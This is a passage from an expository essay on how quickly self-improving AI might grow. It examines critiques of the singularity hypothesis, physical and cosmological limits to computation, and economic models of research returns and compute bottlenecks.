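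Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what produces it. Airspeed records rose through several generations of engine, and a good engineer could have calculated that the last of them, the ramjet, would reach its limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. If nobody understands the process, he recommends assuming that the trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current period of AI progress from 2019, so he would expect it to continue for about seven more years, with a 22 per cent chance that it ends in less than two.

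The 22 per cent comes from a formula in which a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of T/(T + t) of lasting at least another t years. With T = 7 and t = 2, that probability is 7/9, or 78 per cent, which leaves a 22 per cent chance that the trend ends sooner. The result depends heavily on the starting date. Someone who counted from the first electronic computers would get about eighty more years, because they would be asking about a different trend. Alexander offers the rule only for people who have no better information, and it is a poor guide to physical limits because people know a good deal about them.

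A limit might also be practical. Vinding argues in *The future of growth* that engineering and economic constraints will probably stop Moore's law well before it reaches the ultimate limits that physicists have calculated. If the same is true of self-improvement, machines may never reach the physical limit assumed in the slow case. But to count as a singularity on the size view, they would only need to get far beyond human ability, which could happen long before they reached either kind of limit.

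### Brakes and ceilings

Some critics are more concerned with the difficulty of progress than with its limits. Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook together, observe that improvement in a particular technology tends to accelerate and then level off rather than continue to a finite-time singularity. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued in 2011 that there is a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more.

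A brake can slow growth without stopping it. In the example with p = 0.5, each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer than the one before, but the machine still eventually passes any given level. Allen's brake could therefore produce the slow case. It would prevent superintelligence only if progress became so slow that people gave up, or if the gains shrank quickly enough to add up to a finite total.

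The most detailed recent criticism, by the philosopher David Thorstad, is also mainly about speed. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he defines the hypothesis as the claim that AI systems able to improve themselves will "quickly" surpass average human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He argues that its assumptions about growth are "undersupported", a weaker charge than in his 2022 working paper, where he called them "implausible". Diminishing returns are one of his five reasons for doubt. He doesn't think they settle the matter, since a supporter can always assume faster growth to make up for them. He objects that supporters, including Chalmers and Bostrom, haven't given good enough arguments for such strong assumptions.

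He criticizes, among other claims, Bostrom's claim about *recalcitrance*, a measure of how hard a system is to improve. In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the speed of improvement equals the effort put into it divided by recalcitrance. Bostrom suggested that past progress in hardware and software amounts to a doubling of machine intelligence every 18 months. If human effort stayed the same, recalcitrance must have halved with each doubling. If this continues once machines do the research, each doubling of intelligence doubles the effort and halves recalcitrance, so improvement becomes four times as fast. This is growth with p = 2, which reaches infinity in finite time.

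Thorstad thinks Bostrom has the direction wrong. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, so recalcitrance has been rising. The disagreement depends partly on how one measures intelligence, but its effect on growth is easy to calculate. If the effort is proportional to the machine's intelligence I, and recalcitrance is proportional to I^s, the growth exponent is

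p = 1 − s

Bostrom assumes that s = −1. If the difficulty stays the same, s is 0 and growth is exponential. If the difficulty rises with the square root of intelligence, s and p are both 0.5, as in the example that takes 20,000 years. Even if s is above 1, the machine keeps improving, but by less each year.

So even if Thorstad is right that improvement keeps getting harder, the slow case could still happen, as long as the machines keep working at it. This wouldn't refute him, because the hypothesis he criticizes includes the word "quickly". Riley Harris's *Summary* for the Global Priorities Institute, which published the working paper, also includes speed in its definition, but later calls the process only "perhaps very rapid". Anyone who leaves speed out of the definition can accept much of what Thorstad says about growth and still expect a singularity.

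### A limit far above human ability

Chalmers replied to objections about limits by saying that human brains are probably far below them. Suppose that a machine's ability follows a logistic curve, starting at human level, growing by 10 per cent a year at first, and with a ceiling of one million times human level. It reaches 100 times human level after 46 years, when its growth rate has fallen only from 10 per cent to 9.999 per cent. Modis's test for detecting the ceiling, a gap of 15 per cent between the logistic and the exponential, would first be met after about 119 years, when the machine would be at 130,000 times human level. Its growth would follow an S-curve, as Modis says, but it would far exceed human ability before the curve differed noticeably from an exponential.

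The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy came to a similar conclusion after first making the opposite case. In 2015, he listed reasons why self-improvement might stall. The AI researcher Toby Walsh published a very similar list the following year in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy compared the two lists and tried to answer both.

Walsh argued that an AI might improve itself infinitely many times while its total improvement stayed bounded, for example if each gain were half the previous one. Yampolskiy answered that shrinking gains can also add up without limit. Both are right about the mathematics, but neither shows which case describes real machines.

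They also discussed limits that come from the tasks themselves. Computer scientists solved checkers (draughts) in 2007, so a program can already play it perfectly, and even a machine a million times more intelligent could not play better. There are also undecidable problems, which no general method can solve, however intelligent its user. Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve impossible problems, and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. Checkers is a harder case for the size view. If the best possible performance on most tasks people care about were not far above what people can do, a machine could gain little from enormous computing power. That seems unlikely for scientific research, where people are still making discoveries that earlier generations missed.

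Yampolskiy said physical limits might be so far away that machines would never reach them in practice, so they wouldn't affect our impression that an intelligence explosion was under way. This reply doesn't quite fit the slow case, in which the machine does reach the limit. Chalmers's reply is more useful here because it requires only that the limit be far above human ability, and a machine that takes 20,000 years to reach the limit still passes through every level below it.

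### If the destination is the same

Hawkins's comment about ending up in the same place is harder to answer than his comment about infinity. Suppose machines reach level one million in two histories, one where they improve themselves and one where human engineers do all the work. If the self-improving machines take 20 years, they have done something that human engineers almost certainly couldn't. If they take 20,000 years, human engineers might have been just as fast. Self-improvement would then have changed neither the final level nor when it was reached, and there would be little reason to treat it as a turning point.

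One objection is that self-improvement and human engineering might not reach the same end point. Hawkins assumed that people could reach the limit without help, but the later machines might be too complicated for any human to design. If human engineers would get stuck at level 50, self-improvement would have a very different result, however slow it was. Even equally powerful machines could produce very different worlds, depending on their goals.

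Supporters of the size view can also accept Hawkins's comparison. For them, the important change is that machines become far more capable than people, whether machines or people bring it about. This position is consistent, but it gives up the idea that self-improvement makes the event special, so they have no reason to call only the self-improving history a singularity.

Other contributors to the same issue of *IEEE Spectrum* applied the word "singularity" to a gradual change. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected machines to become more intelligent "generation by generation" rather than in a sudden "big bang", and wrote that the singularity "will be a period, not an event". John Casti, who builds computer simulations of human systems, thought the idea was sound and the only real issue was how long the singularity would take to unfold.

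Hawkins predicted machines more intelligent than people, but "no runaway growth in intelligence". Apart from his remark that such machines might arrive quickly, his prediction describes the slow case fairly well. If the slow case happened, Hawkins and Brooks could both say they had been right, yet disagree about whether the whole period was a singularity, with Brooks saying it was and Hawkins saying it wasn't.

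## How far away the physical limits are

Chalmers's answer to critics who point to limits works only if the limits are far above human ability. Physicists can calculate how much a machine at a physical limit could compute, and we can compare that with today's computers, although nobody can say how intelligent such a machine would be.

The current computing rate of the world's AI chips can be roughly estimated from their electricity use. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. That is about 3 to 10 gigawatts. Current chips perform about 10^13 arithmetic operations per joule, so together they perform between 3 × 10^22 and 10^23 operations per second. Companies have installed many more chips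 since the note came out in March 2025, so 10^23 is a fair round number for 2026. It could be wrong by a factor of ten, but that is small compared with the distances to the physical limits given below.

### Chips and electricity

Chip production would limit growth before the laws of physics do, because chip factories take years to build and need specialists to run them. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt concluded in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled people makes it unlikely that new factories will bring the cumulative total above 10^36 operations by 2034. That limit still allows a lot of growth, since the chips of 2026 would need about 300,000 years to perform 10^36 operations. It would also rise if AI systems could do the specialists' work.

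Forethought thinks AI's share of the electricity supply could perhaps rise 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 per cent, and that solar power on Earth could give the economy about 3,000 times as much energy as it captures now. Together, these increases would support 300,000 times as many chips of today's efficiency. Further growth would require collecting sunlight in space.

A machine confined to one data centre would reach a limit much sooner. Jafari and colleagues showed how to use a building's power supply, cooling and memory bandwidth to calculate an upper limit on how fast a system inside it can improve. An operator could also impose such a limit deliberately by capping the power.

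Chips can improve only so far without a change of technology. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that transistors will stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres, about the width of three silicon atoms. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that the present type of chip could become another 50 to 1,000 times more energy-efficient. That would be about six to ten more doublings, compared with about 50 since the ENIAC by their figures.

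### The cost of erasing a bit

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum for how much heat a computer must produce when it erases a bit of information:

E ≥ k_B·T·ln 2

T is the temperature in kelvins, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per erasure, so one joule is enough for at most roughly 3 × 10^20 erasures.

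Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* why erasing a bit can produce heat. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. The computer may only move it to another bit, but if it goes into the random motion of molecules, it raises the entropy of the surroundings and so releases heat.

Forethought assumes that an arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. The best possible conventional computer would then perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, three million times as many as today's chips. This limit is about as far away as the limit of one million in the earlier examples, if we measure capability by computing power and the power supply stays the same.

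Landauer's minimum applies only to erasure. NOT, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, erases no information, because its output determines its input. AND does erase information, because an output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a computer can avoid this loss by performing every computation in reversible steps. For example, a Toffoli gate takes three bits, leaves the first two alone, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, which still hold the inputs.

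A reversible computer has no minimum energy use per operation. But it still makes errors, and erasing the wrong bits takes at least the energy set by Landauer's limit. The energy it needs therefore depends on how often it makes errors and how much else it erases.

Colder surroundings would also help, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature. Refrigeration would use at least as much energy as it saved, so the surroundings must already be cold, as in deep space. But a computer in space can get rid of heat only by radiating it, and in Lloyd's formula the number of bits a surface can radiate per second rises with the cube of the temperature. Cooling a computer from 300 kelvins to 30 cuts the minimum energy per erasure to a tenth, but it also cuts the number of bits the same surface can radiate per second to a thousandth. A machine with little energy and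 plenty of time could therefore do more computation by running cold and slowly.

### One kilogram of matter

Even a perfectly reversible computer has a maximum speed. Hans Bremermann proposed in the 1960s that a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, this is 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second. Lloyd mentions that critics faulted such limits, partly for resting on a misreading of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

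Lloyd instead used a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A system with average energy E needs at least a time πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is h/2π. Since every logical operation involves such a change,

operations per second ≤ 2E/πħ

If all the energy in a kilogram of matter (mc²) goes into computing, the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, exactly four times Bremermann's number. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't help, because each one slows in proportion.

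Memory has a limit too. Jacob Bekenstein found that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE/(ħ·c·ln 2)

bits. For a kilogram in a litre this gives about 10^42. Lloyd's own estimate for the same kilogram, converted entirely into radiation, is only 2 × 10^31 bits. Bekenstein's bound is much looser because it has to cover every possible object, including black holes, which are the only things that reach it.

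Neither bound depends on current technology, so only new physics could loosen them. The true limits may be lower. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits a thousand times tighter than Lloyd's for computers that work in parallel, and a billion times tighter for those that do one thing at a time.

Lloyd didn't expect anyone to build his "ultimate laptop". Its memory would be at over half a billion degrees and look like a thermonuclear explosion. To avoid overheating, it could make at most one error in every ten billion operations, and even then it would need 4 × 10^26 watts, the entire output of the Sun, to remove its errors.

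He thought ordinary matter was a more realistic material. If most of the atomic nuclei in a kilogram each stored a bit and interacted through normal electromagnetic forces, they could perform about 10^40 operations per second. But if each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would use 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a million times as much as humanity uses. So this limit is also out of reach without reversible computing. Getting data in and out would also be difficult, because reading a memory of 10^23 bits at a trillion bits per second would take thousands of years.

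Lloyd counted elementary logical operations, and one arithmetic operation may need hundreds or thousands of them. The gap between his figures and today's chips is therefore a few powers of ten smaller than it looks in this table.

| Computer | Operations per second | What would raise the figure |
|---|---|---|
| The world's AI chips in 2026 | about 10^23 (arithmetic) | More chips and more power |
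| The same power with the best chips of the present type | 5 × 10^24 to 10^26 (arithmetic) | A different type of chip |
| The same power at Landauer's limit, at room temperature | 3 × 10^29 (arithmetic) | Reversible computing, cold surroundings |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10^40 (logical) | Unlocking the energy in its mass |
| The Sun's whole output at Landauer's limit, at room temperature | 10^46 (arithmetic) | Reversible computing, cold surroundings, more stars |
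| One kilogram with all its energy in use | 5 × 10^50 (logical) | New physics |

### The observable universe

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applied the same reasoning to everything we could have received light from since the Big Bang. Ignoring small factors, he found that it can have performed at most

(t/t_P)² ≈ 10^120

operations, where t is the age of the universe and t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^−44 seconds. Its matter and energy could store about 10^90 bits, or perhaps 10^120 if gravity can store information as well, which nobody can settle without a quantum theory of gravity. For comparison, he estimated that all the computers ever built had performed no more than about 2 × 10^31 operations by 2001.

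In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculated a limit on the energy available for future computation. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so there is a horizon, about 14 billion light years away, beyond which things recede too fast for their light to reach us. Krauss and Starkman imagined self-replicating machines that leave home in every direction at nearly the speed of light, turn the matter they find into radiation, and beam it back. Only machines that stop within half the distance to the horizon can get energy home, which limits them to an eighth of the volume. The expansion also stretches the radiation on its way back, leaving an average of an eighth of its energy. The total collected is therefore 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

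The horizon also sets a minimum temperature of about 3 × 10^−30 kelvins. A computer can't get colder than this without spending energy on refrigeration. Dividing the collected energy by Landauer's minimum energy per bit at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits, which is the most information anyone could process at home in the entire future. Computing with the matter where it lies would avoid the losses from beaming its energy back. But distant computers have a limited time before they lose contact, and Krauss and Starkman found that they would process only about a sixth as much.

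Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. Their bound amounts to about 399 doublings from a single bit, which would take 598 years at 18 months each. If we start from the 3 × 10^30 operations that AI chips could perform in 2026, and count one bit per operation, about 300 doublings remain. On paper, these would take 450 years at the same pace. Even growth as slow as 3 per cent a year would reach the limit in 7,000 years, which is less time than has passed since people began farming.

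Reversible computing is the main way around this bound as well. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, an earlier paper by Krauss and Starkman, called almost heatless computation the "only remaining hope" for life that never ends. Under certain assumptions about how a computer sheds heat, they found a mathematical solution that allows infinitely many computations with a finite amount of energy. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), which reviews their debate with the physicist Freeman Dyson, describes reversible computing as highly promising but repeats their objection that erasing information still uses energy. A reversible machine with a finite memory would eventually have to erase something or repeat earlier states, and repeating them would hardly count as endless progress.

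### Forty-four doublings to the Sun

Energy is easier to picture than operations per second. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Sun puts out about 4 × 10^26 watts. The number of doublings from one to the other is

log₂(4 × 10^26 / 2 × 10^13) ≈ 44

If energy use grows by 3 per cent a year, it doubles every 23.4 years and reaches the Sun's total output in a little over 1,000 years, or in 44 years if it doubles annually. A rate of 3 per cent is only slightly above the average since 1960. That year, Dyson proposed that an advanced civilization might surround its star with a shell to collect all its energy. He put human power use at 4 terawatts, according to *On the resolution of a weak Fermi paradox* (2021), and it has since grown by about 2.5 per cent a year to reach 20 terawatts.

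Both paths are exponential, so their percentage growth rate never rises, and neither counts as a singularity on the growth view. Yet with yearly doubling, a civilization would go from the output of today's power stations to that of the whole Sun within one human lifetime. The limit would also look remote until shortly before the civilization reached it. With three doublings to go, seven-eighths of the Sun's output would still be escaping into space.

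### Growth by building more

A machine can grow by acquiring more chips, energy and matter without improving its design. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, did not count this as recursive self-improvement. He argued that a system doesn't get better at improving itself by buying more of the memory it already has, but does by inventing a faster kind. The distinction matters for slow self-improvement because a system can keep acquiring resources after good ideas for improving its design have run out.

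Forethought describes three feedback loops, in which AI develops better software, designs better chips, or builds more chips with the help of robots. An intelligence explosion could run on the first loop alone, on the first two, or on all three. The researchers expressed the limits in powers of ten of "effective compute", a measure that counts better software as if it were extra hardware:

| Feedback loops involved | Room for growth, in powers of ten |
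|---|---|
| Software | about 12 |
| Software and chip design | about 18 |
| All three, with energy collected on Earth | about 23 |
| All three, with all the Sun's energy | about 32 |

Forethought calls these estimates rough. The 12 powers of ten for software is probably the least certain, because it starts from a guess about how efficiently human brains learn. The hardware figures are more certain. Even if software could not improve any further, computing power could still grow by about 20 powers of ten, or about 66 doublings.

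Building more chips requires more factories, mines and power stations, so the third loop eventually involves all of industry. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast a fully automated industry could grow. If machines do all the work, producing more of everything requires only the inputs listed in the tables, so growth doesn't have to wait for more workers to be born and trained. The article estimates that physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now.

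Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview about the same kind of calculation, also gives roughly annual doubling, even with heavy regulation, but the shared method means this isn't independent support. It also argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier, although thermodynamics limits how fast physical things can grow. Its main weakness is assuming that machines can do every job, which leaves out the weak links that Jones expects to slow growth.

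Suppose a collection of machines can build a complete copy of itself in a year. It then doubles every year, whatever its size. This is growth with p = 1. For growth to accelerate, the machines also have to get faster at copying themselves. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss three phases in which this might happen. At first AI directs human workers, then machines reproduce without them, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week.

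Duckweed on a pond can double weekly, so that rate isn't physically absurd. But an industry that doubled its power use every week would go from 20 terawatts to the Sun's whole output in 44 weeks. Spacecraft take months or years to travel between planets, so transport delays would probably slow an industry spreading through the solar system long before it ran out of sunlight.

### Why expansion has to slow down

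Suppose a civilization's energy use doubles every year until it reaches the Sun's entire output in year 44. To double again by year 45, the civilization needs a second star as bright as the Sun. The nearest, Alpha Centauri A, is more than four light years away, so growth has to slow down because even the fastest possible ship leaving in year 44 would not arrive until year 48.

A civilization that grew by 3 per cent a year would run into the same problem later. Our part of the galaxy has about one star for every 300 cubic light years. Within 500 years of leaving home, the civilization would need more stars than it could reach, even if its ships travelled at the speed of light and every star were as bright as the Sun. Most stars are much dimmer, so the shortage would come sooner.

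From then on, geometry sets the pace. If the frontier moves outward at a fixed speed v, then after t years the civilization occupies a sphere with a volume of

V = (4/3)π(vt)³

The sphere doubles in volume when t rises by a factor of the cube root of 2, which is about 1.26. So after 1,000 years of expansion, the next doubling takes 260 years, and after 10,000 years it takes 2,600. The growth rate is 3/t a year, which is 3 per cent after 100 years and 0.3 per cent after 1,000. Faster ships don't change this rate, because v cancels out.

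If resources I are proportional to t³, then dI/dt is proportional to t², and therefore to I^(2/3). In the form used earlier, the growth exponent p is 2/3, well below 1. A process that accelerated until it reached the Sun's output would grow like the slow case from then on.

The 2009 paper *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* also describes an expanding sphere. Its frontier moves at a tenth of the speed of light if the travellers never pause between trips. After 1,000 years, the sphere would have a radius of 100 light years and contain more than 10,000 stars. The paper argues that civilizations probably can't sustain exponential growth, which might explain why we haven't seen any. It adds that slower-growing civilizations could still be highly intelligent and technologically capable.

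Most of the Milky Way's stars, however, lie in a disc about 1,000 light years thick rather than a sphere. At a tenth of the speed of light, the expanding civilization would reach the top and bottom of the disc after about 5,000 years and could then spread only sideways. The number of stars within reach would then rise with the square of time, which makes p equal to 1/2, as in the example that takes 20,000 years.

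### The last galaxies within reach

Expanding to other galaxies would make cubic growth possible again on a larger scale. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, argued that a civilization that already spans the stars could launch a project to colonize the entire reachable universe with modest amounts of energy and resources. According to a LessWrong summary, *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, it could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 per cent and 4.13 billion at 99 per cent.

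The numbers are finite because space keeps expanding while the ships travel. Astronomers describe distant galaxies by their redshift, which measures how much the expansion has stretched their light. *A Map of the Universe* calculates that we can never reach a galaxy with a redshift above 1.69, even with a light signal. *The Expanding Universe* (2025) puts the boundary at about 1.8. We can still see many galaxies beyond it, including most of those in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, because the light we see left them long ago.

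In the simplified universe that Krauss and Starkman used, light leaving today will after t years have reached matter that is now within a distance of

(c/H)·(1 − e^(−Ht))

where H is the rate of expansion and 1/H is about 14 billion years. While t is small compared with 14 billion years, the distance grows steadily and the volume grows with the cube of time. Later the exponential term takes over. Light will have crossed only a quarter of the total reachable volume after 14 billion years, and 86 per cent after 42 billion. The growth in resources then fades out, without a collision or a shortage at home to mark the end.

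*A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars. If they were all like the Sun, their combined power output would be only 71 doublings above the Sun's. An industry that started with the Sun's full output and doubled every year would reach that total in 71 years if distance didn't matter, but because of distance it would take tens of billions of years.

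It is less clear whether a machine that expands like this is still improving itself. When it is 200 light years across, a discovery at one edge takes two centuries to reach the other. If it already has the best possible computers, expanding only adds more of them, which isn't recursive self-improvement by Yampolskiy's distinction. In that case, the machine would have finished improving near its first star, perhaps very quickly.

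## Whether better algorithms make growth speed up or slow down

A machine can also improve without more chips or power, by using better algorithms. An *algorithm* is a step-by-step method for solving a problem, and a better one gets the same result with fewer operations. *Software efficiency* is how much a fixed set of chips can do. When it doubles, chips that could run a thousand AI researchers can run two thousand, and the extra thousand can help look for the next improvement. But later improvements are often harder to find. Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

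### The research equation

Economists who study innovation put both effects into one equation. For software it is

dA/dt = k·A^(1−β)·L^λ

Here A is software efficiency, L is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the overall speed. We can think of L as the number of equally able researchers, human or machine.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually lower because a larger group duplicates more work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find, which is what Allen meant by a complexity brake. If β is 0, a team of fixed size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it adds the same amount every year, so its percentage gains shrink.

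Suppose AI systems do all the research and the hardware stays the same. The number of AI researchers then rises in proportion to software efficiency, so we can replace L with A:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation from the three example paths, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually state the condition in terms of the ratio

r = λ/β

which has to be above 1.

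The ratio, r, is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research put into a field doubles. Doubling the research multiplies efficiency by about 2.3 (2^1.2) if r = 1.2, but only by about 1.6 if r = 0.7. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce. If r = 1.2, the larger workforce more than makes up for further improvements being harder to find, so the next doubling comes sooner, but if r = 0.7 it doesn't, and the next doubling takes longer.

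When r is below 1, progress still never stops by itself. In the long run A is proportional to t^(1/(β−λ)), which eventually passes any level. This is the slow case, and so is r equal to 1, where growth is exponential. When r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date in the equation, which is the Type II explosion of Aghion and colleagues.

### Twenty doublings

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it. Twenty doublings multiply efficiency by about a million.

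| r | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Twentieth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.9 years | 3.6 years | 13 days |
| 1 | 5 years | 10 years | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 15 years | 136 years | 26 years |

With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity about three months after the millionfold gain. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the last. The growth exponent is then also 0.7, close to the value of 2/3 for a civilization spreading through space at a fixed speed. A machine confined to one building could therefore follow nearly the same growth curve as that civilization, though for different reasons.

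The ratio r shows whether growth accelerates, but β affects how strongly. If r stays at 0.7, the millionfold gain takes 32 years when β is 0.5 and almost 4,000 years when β is 2. We can therefore learn from r alone that we are in the slow case, but not whether the gain would take decades or millennia.

The length of the first doubling also matters, as the speed constant c did in the earlier examples. If a company replaced a few thousand human researchers with millions of AI ones and the first doubling took only a week, the system with r = 0.7 would reach the millionfold gain in about five years.

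### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky asked in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment. A mind can reinvest in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and the question is whether each round of improvement makes possible another at least as large. He wanted both sides of the debate to write down their return curves so they could say which historical observations would prove a curve wrong.

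One of his main pieces of evidence was human evolution. Human brains are three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and natural selection produced that difference in several million years. Large brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous. If each increase in size had brought much less benefit than the one before, selection should have stopped favoring larger brains early on. Instead, brains kept growing, and the later ones could do things, such as science, that the earlier ones couldn't do at all.

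Natural selection also didn't get better at designing brains as the brains improved, so the evolution of brains shows the returns from roughly constant effort, without reinvestment. A machine that redesigned itself would also benefit from feedback. In terms of the research equation, Yudkowsky was arguing that β is small.

This evidence is suggestive, but it has another possible explanation. As our ancestors developed language and tools, a clever individual could learn more from others, which may have made a larger brain more useful. Selection could then have kept enlarging brains even if improving them was getting harder. The record also stops at the human level, while the slow case requires improvements far above it.

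Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping computer chips improving at the pace of Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. People often cite this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because each researcher now contributes far less to that pace than one did then.

But the same figures imply a high r. Research increased 18-fold, which is about four doublings, and over the same four decades or so the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Dividing 21 by four gives an r of about 5, meaning that each doubling of research still produced about five doublings of density even as ideas got harder to find. Thorstad can therefore be right about diminishing returns while r is still above 1. The chip figures don't establish r for software, because chip design is a separate feedback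 loop and transistor density isn't the same as intelligence.

### Estimates for software

Researchers estimate r for software in the same way, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works when both rates have been steady for a long time, because the growing effort must then have just made up for the growing difficulty.

Epoch AI applied this method to several kinds of software in 2024. Its most detailed data came from Stockfish, a chess program whose volunteer developers publish records of the changes they test. The estimate for Stockfish was about 0.8, below the threshold of 1 for acceleration. Estimates for some other kinds of software, including image recognition, were above 1 but had wide margins of error.

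For language models, gains in efficiency are easier to measure than research effort. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Epoch AI researchers and others, estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is about one and a half doublings of efficiency a year. If research effort doubled every year, r is about 1.5. If it tripled, r is about 0.95. Nobody has a reliable count of the researchers who contributed, or a good way to allow for differences in their ability, so reasonable estimates of r can easily fall on either side of 1.

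Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, reviewed evidence of this kind and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. If so, AI systems that did all the research could set off a runaway process without more chips. Davidson and Houlden later used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a middle value of about 1.2. Small errors in the data could push it below the threshold.

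Past data may understate or overstate r. Better software may make AI researchers cleverer as well as more numerous, in which case r would be higher than a headcount suggests. But human researchers also had more chips each year to test their ideas on. If growth in the supply of chips accounts for half of past progress and then stops, an apparent r of 1.2 falls to 0.6.

### Whether scarce computing power blocks acceleration

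AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas, which takes computing power. If a company had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might be waiting to run their tests. As with Nordhaus's capital and labour, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between researchers and computing power. If it is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress.

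Suppose research depends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments, and that the company starts with one unit of each. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, ten times as many researchers with the same computing power produce 4.3 times as much research, and a thousand times as many produce 266 times as much. If the elasticity is 0.5, ten times as many researchers produce only 1.8 times as much, and no number of researchers can more than double the amount of research.

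In the second case, the company eventually behaves like a team of fixed size. If β is 1, its software improves by the same amount each year, a growth exponent of zero. This is slower than any path in the table, though the growth never stops by itself. A severe shortage of computing power would therefore turn a possible explosion into an especially slow version of the slow case.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of the AI developers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If a company can easily replace researchers with computing power, it should have shifted its spending heavily towards computing power. If it needs the two together, the price change should have had little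 effect on its ratio of computing power to researchers.

Their answer depended on how they measured computing power. When they counted all of a company's research computing, the elasticity was about 2.6, so researchers could replace experiments fairly easily. They also counted how many experiments the company could run at the scale of its most advanced models. Each such experiment took more computing power as the models grew. On this measure the elasticity was about zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more computing.

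The dispute is therefore partly about whether small experiments can replace large ones. AI researchers can do most of their testing cheaply if improvements that work in a small model usually work in a large one, but they need expensive full-scale tests if some ideas fail only at full scale. Whitfill and Wu had data from only four companies, over a decade when human researchers did nearly all the work, so they couldn't show which is true of a fully automated laboratory.

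Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, which weakens the bottleneck. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many small models of a given quality. The supply of experiments then rises along with the number of AI researchers, so neither has to limit the other. This argument fails for experiments that must use as much raw computing power as the company's largest training runs, because they are meant to test something at that scale and a better algorithm doesn't let them use less.

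Eth and Davidson examined another bottleneck, the months it takes to train a new AI system from scratch. With r = 1.2, the sixth doubling in the example takes three months, and later ones take less. If every doubling required a new three-month training run, growth would stop accelerating at that point, after a 32-fold gain. They thought a company might get around this, for example by using some of its efficiency gains to shorten training or by improving a system it had already trained. Efficiency gains used to shorten training, however, can't also be used to make the next system more capable.

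### How good an algorithm can be

An *algorithmic ceiling* is the most capability that better software can get out of a fixed amount of hardware. Mathematicians have proved where this ceiling is for a few problems, such as sorting a list by comparing two items at a time.

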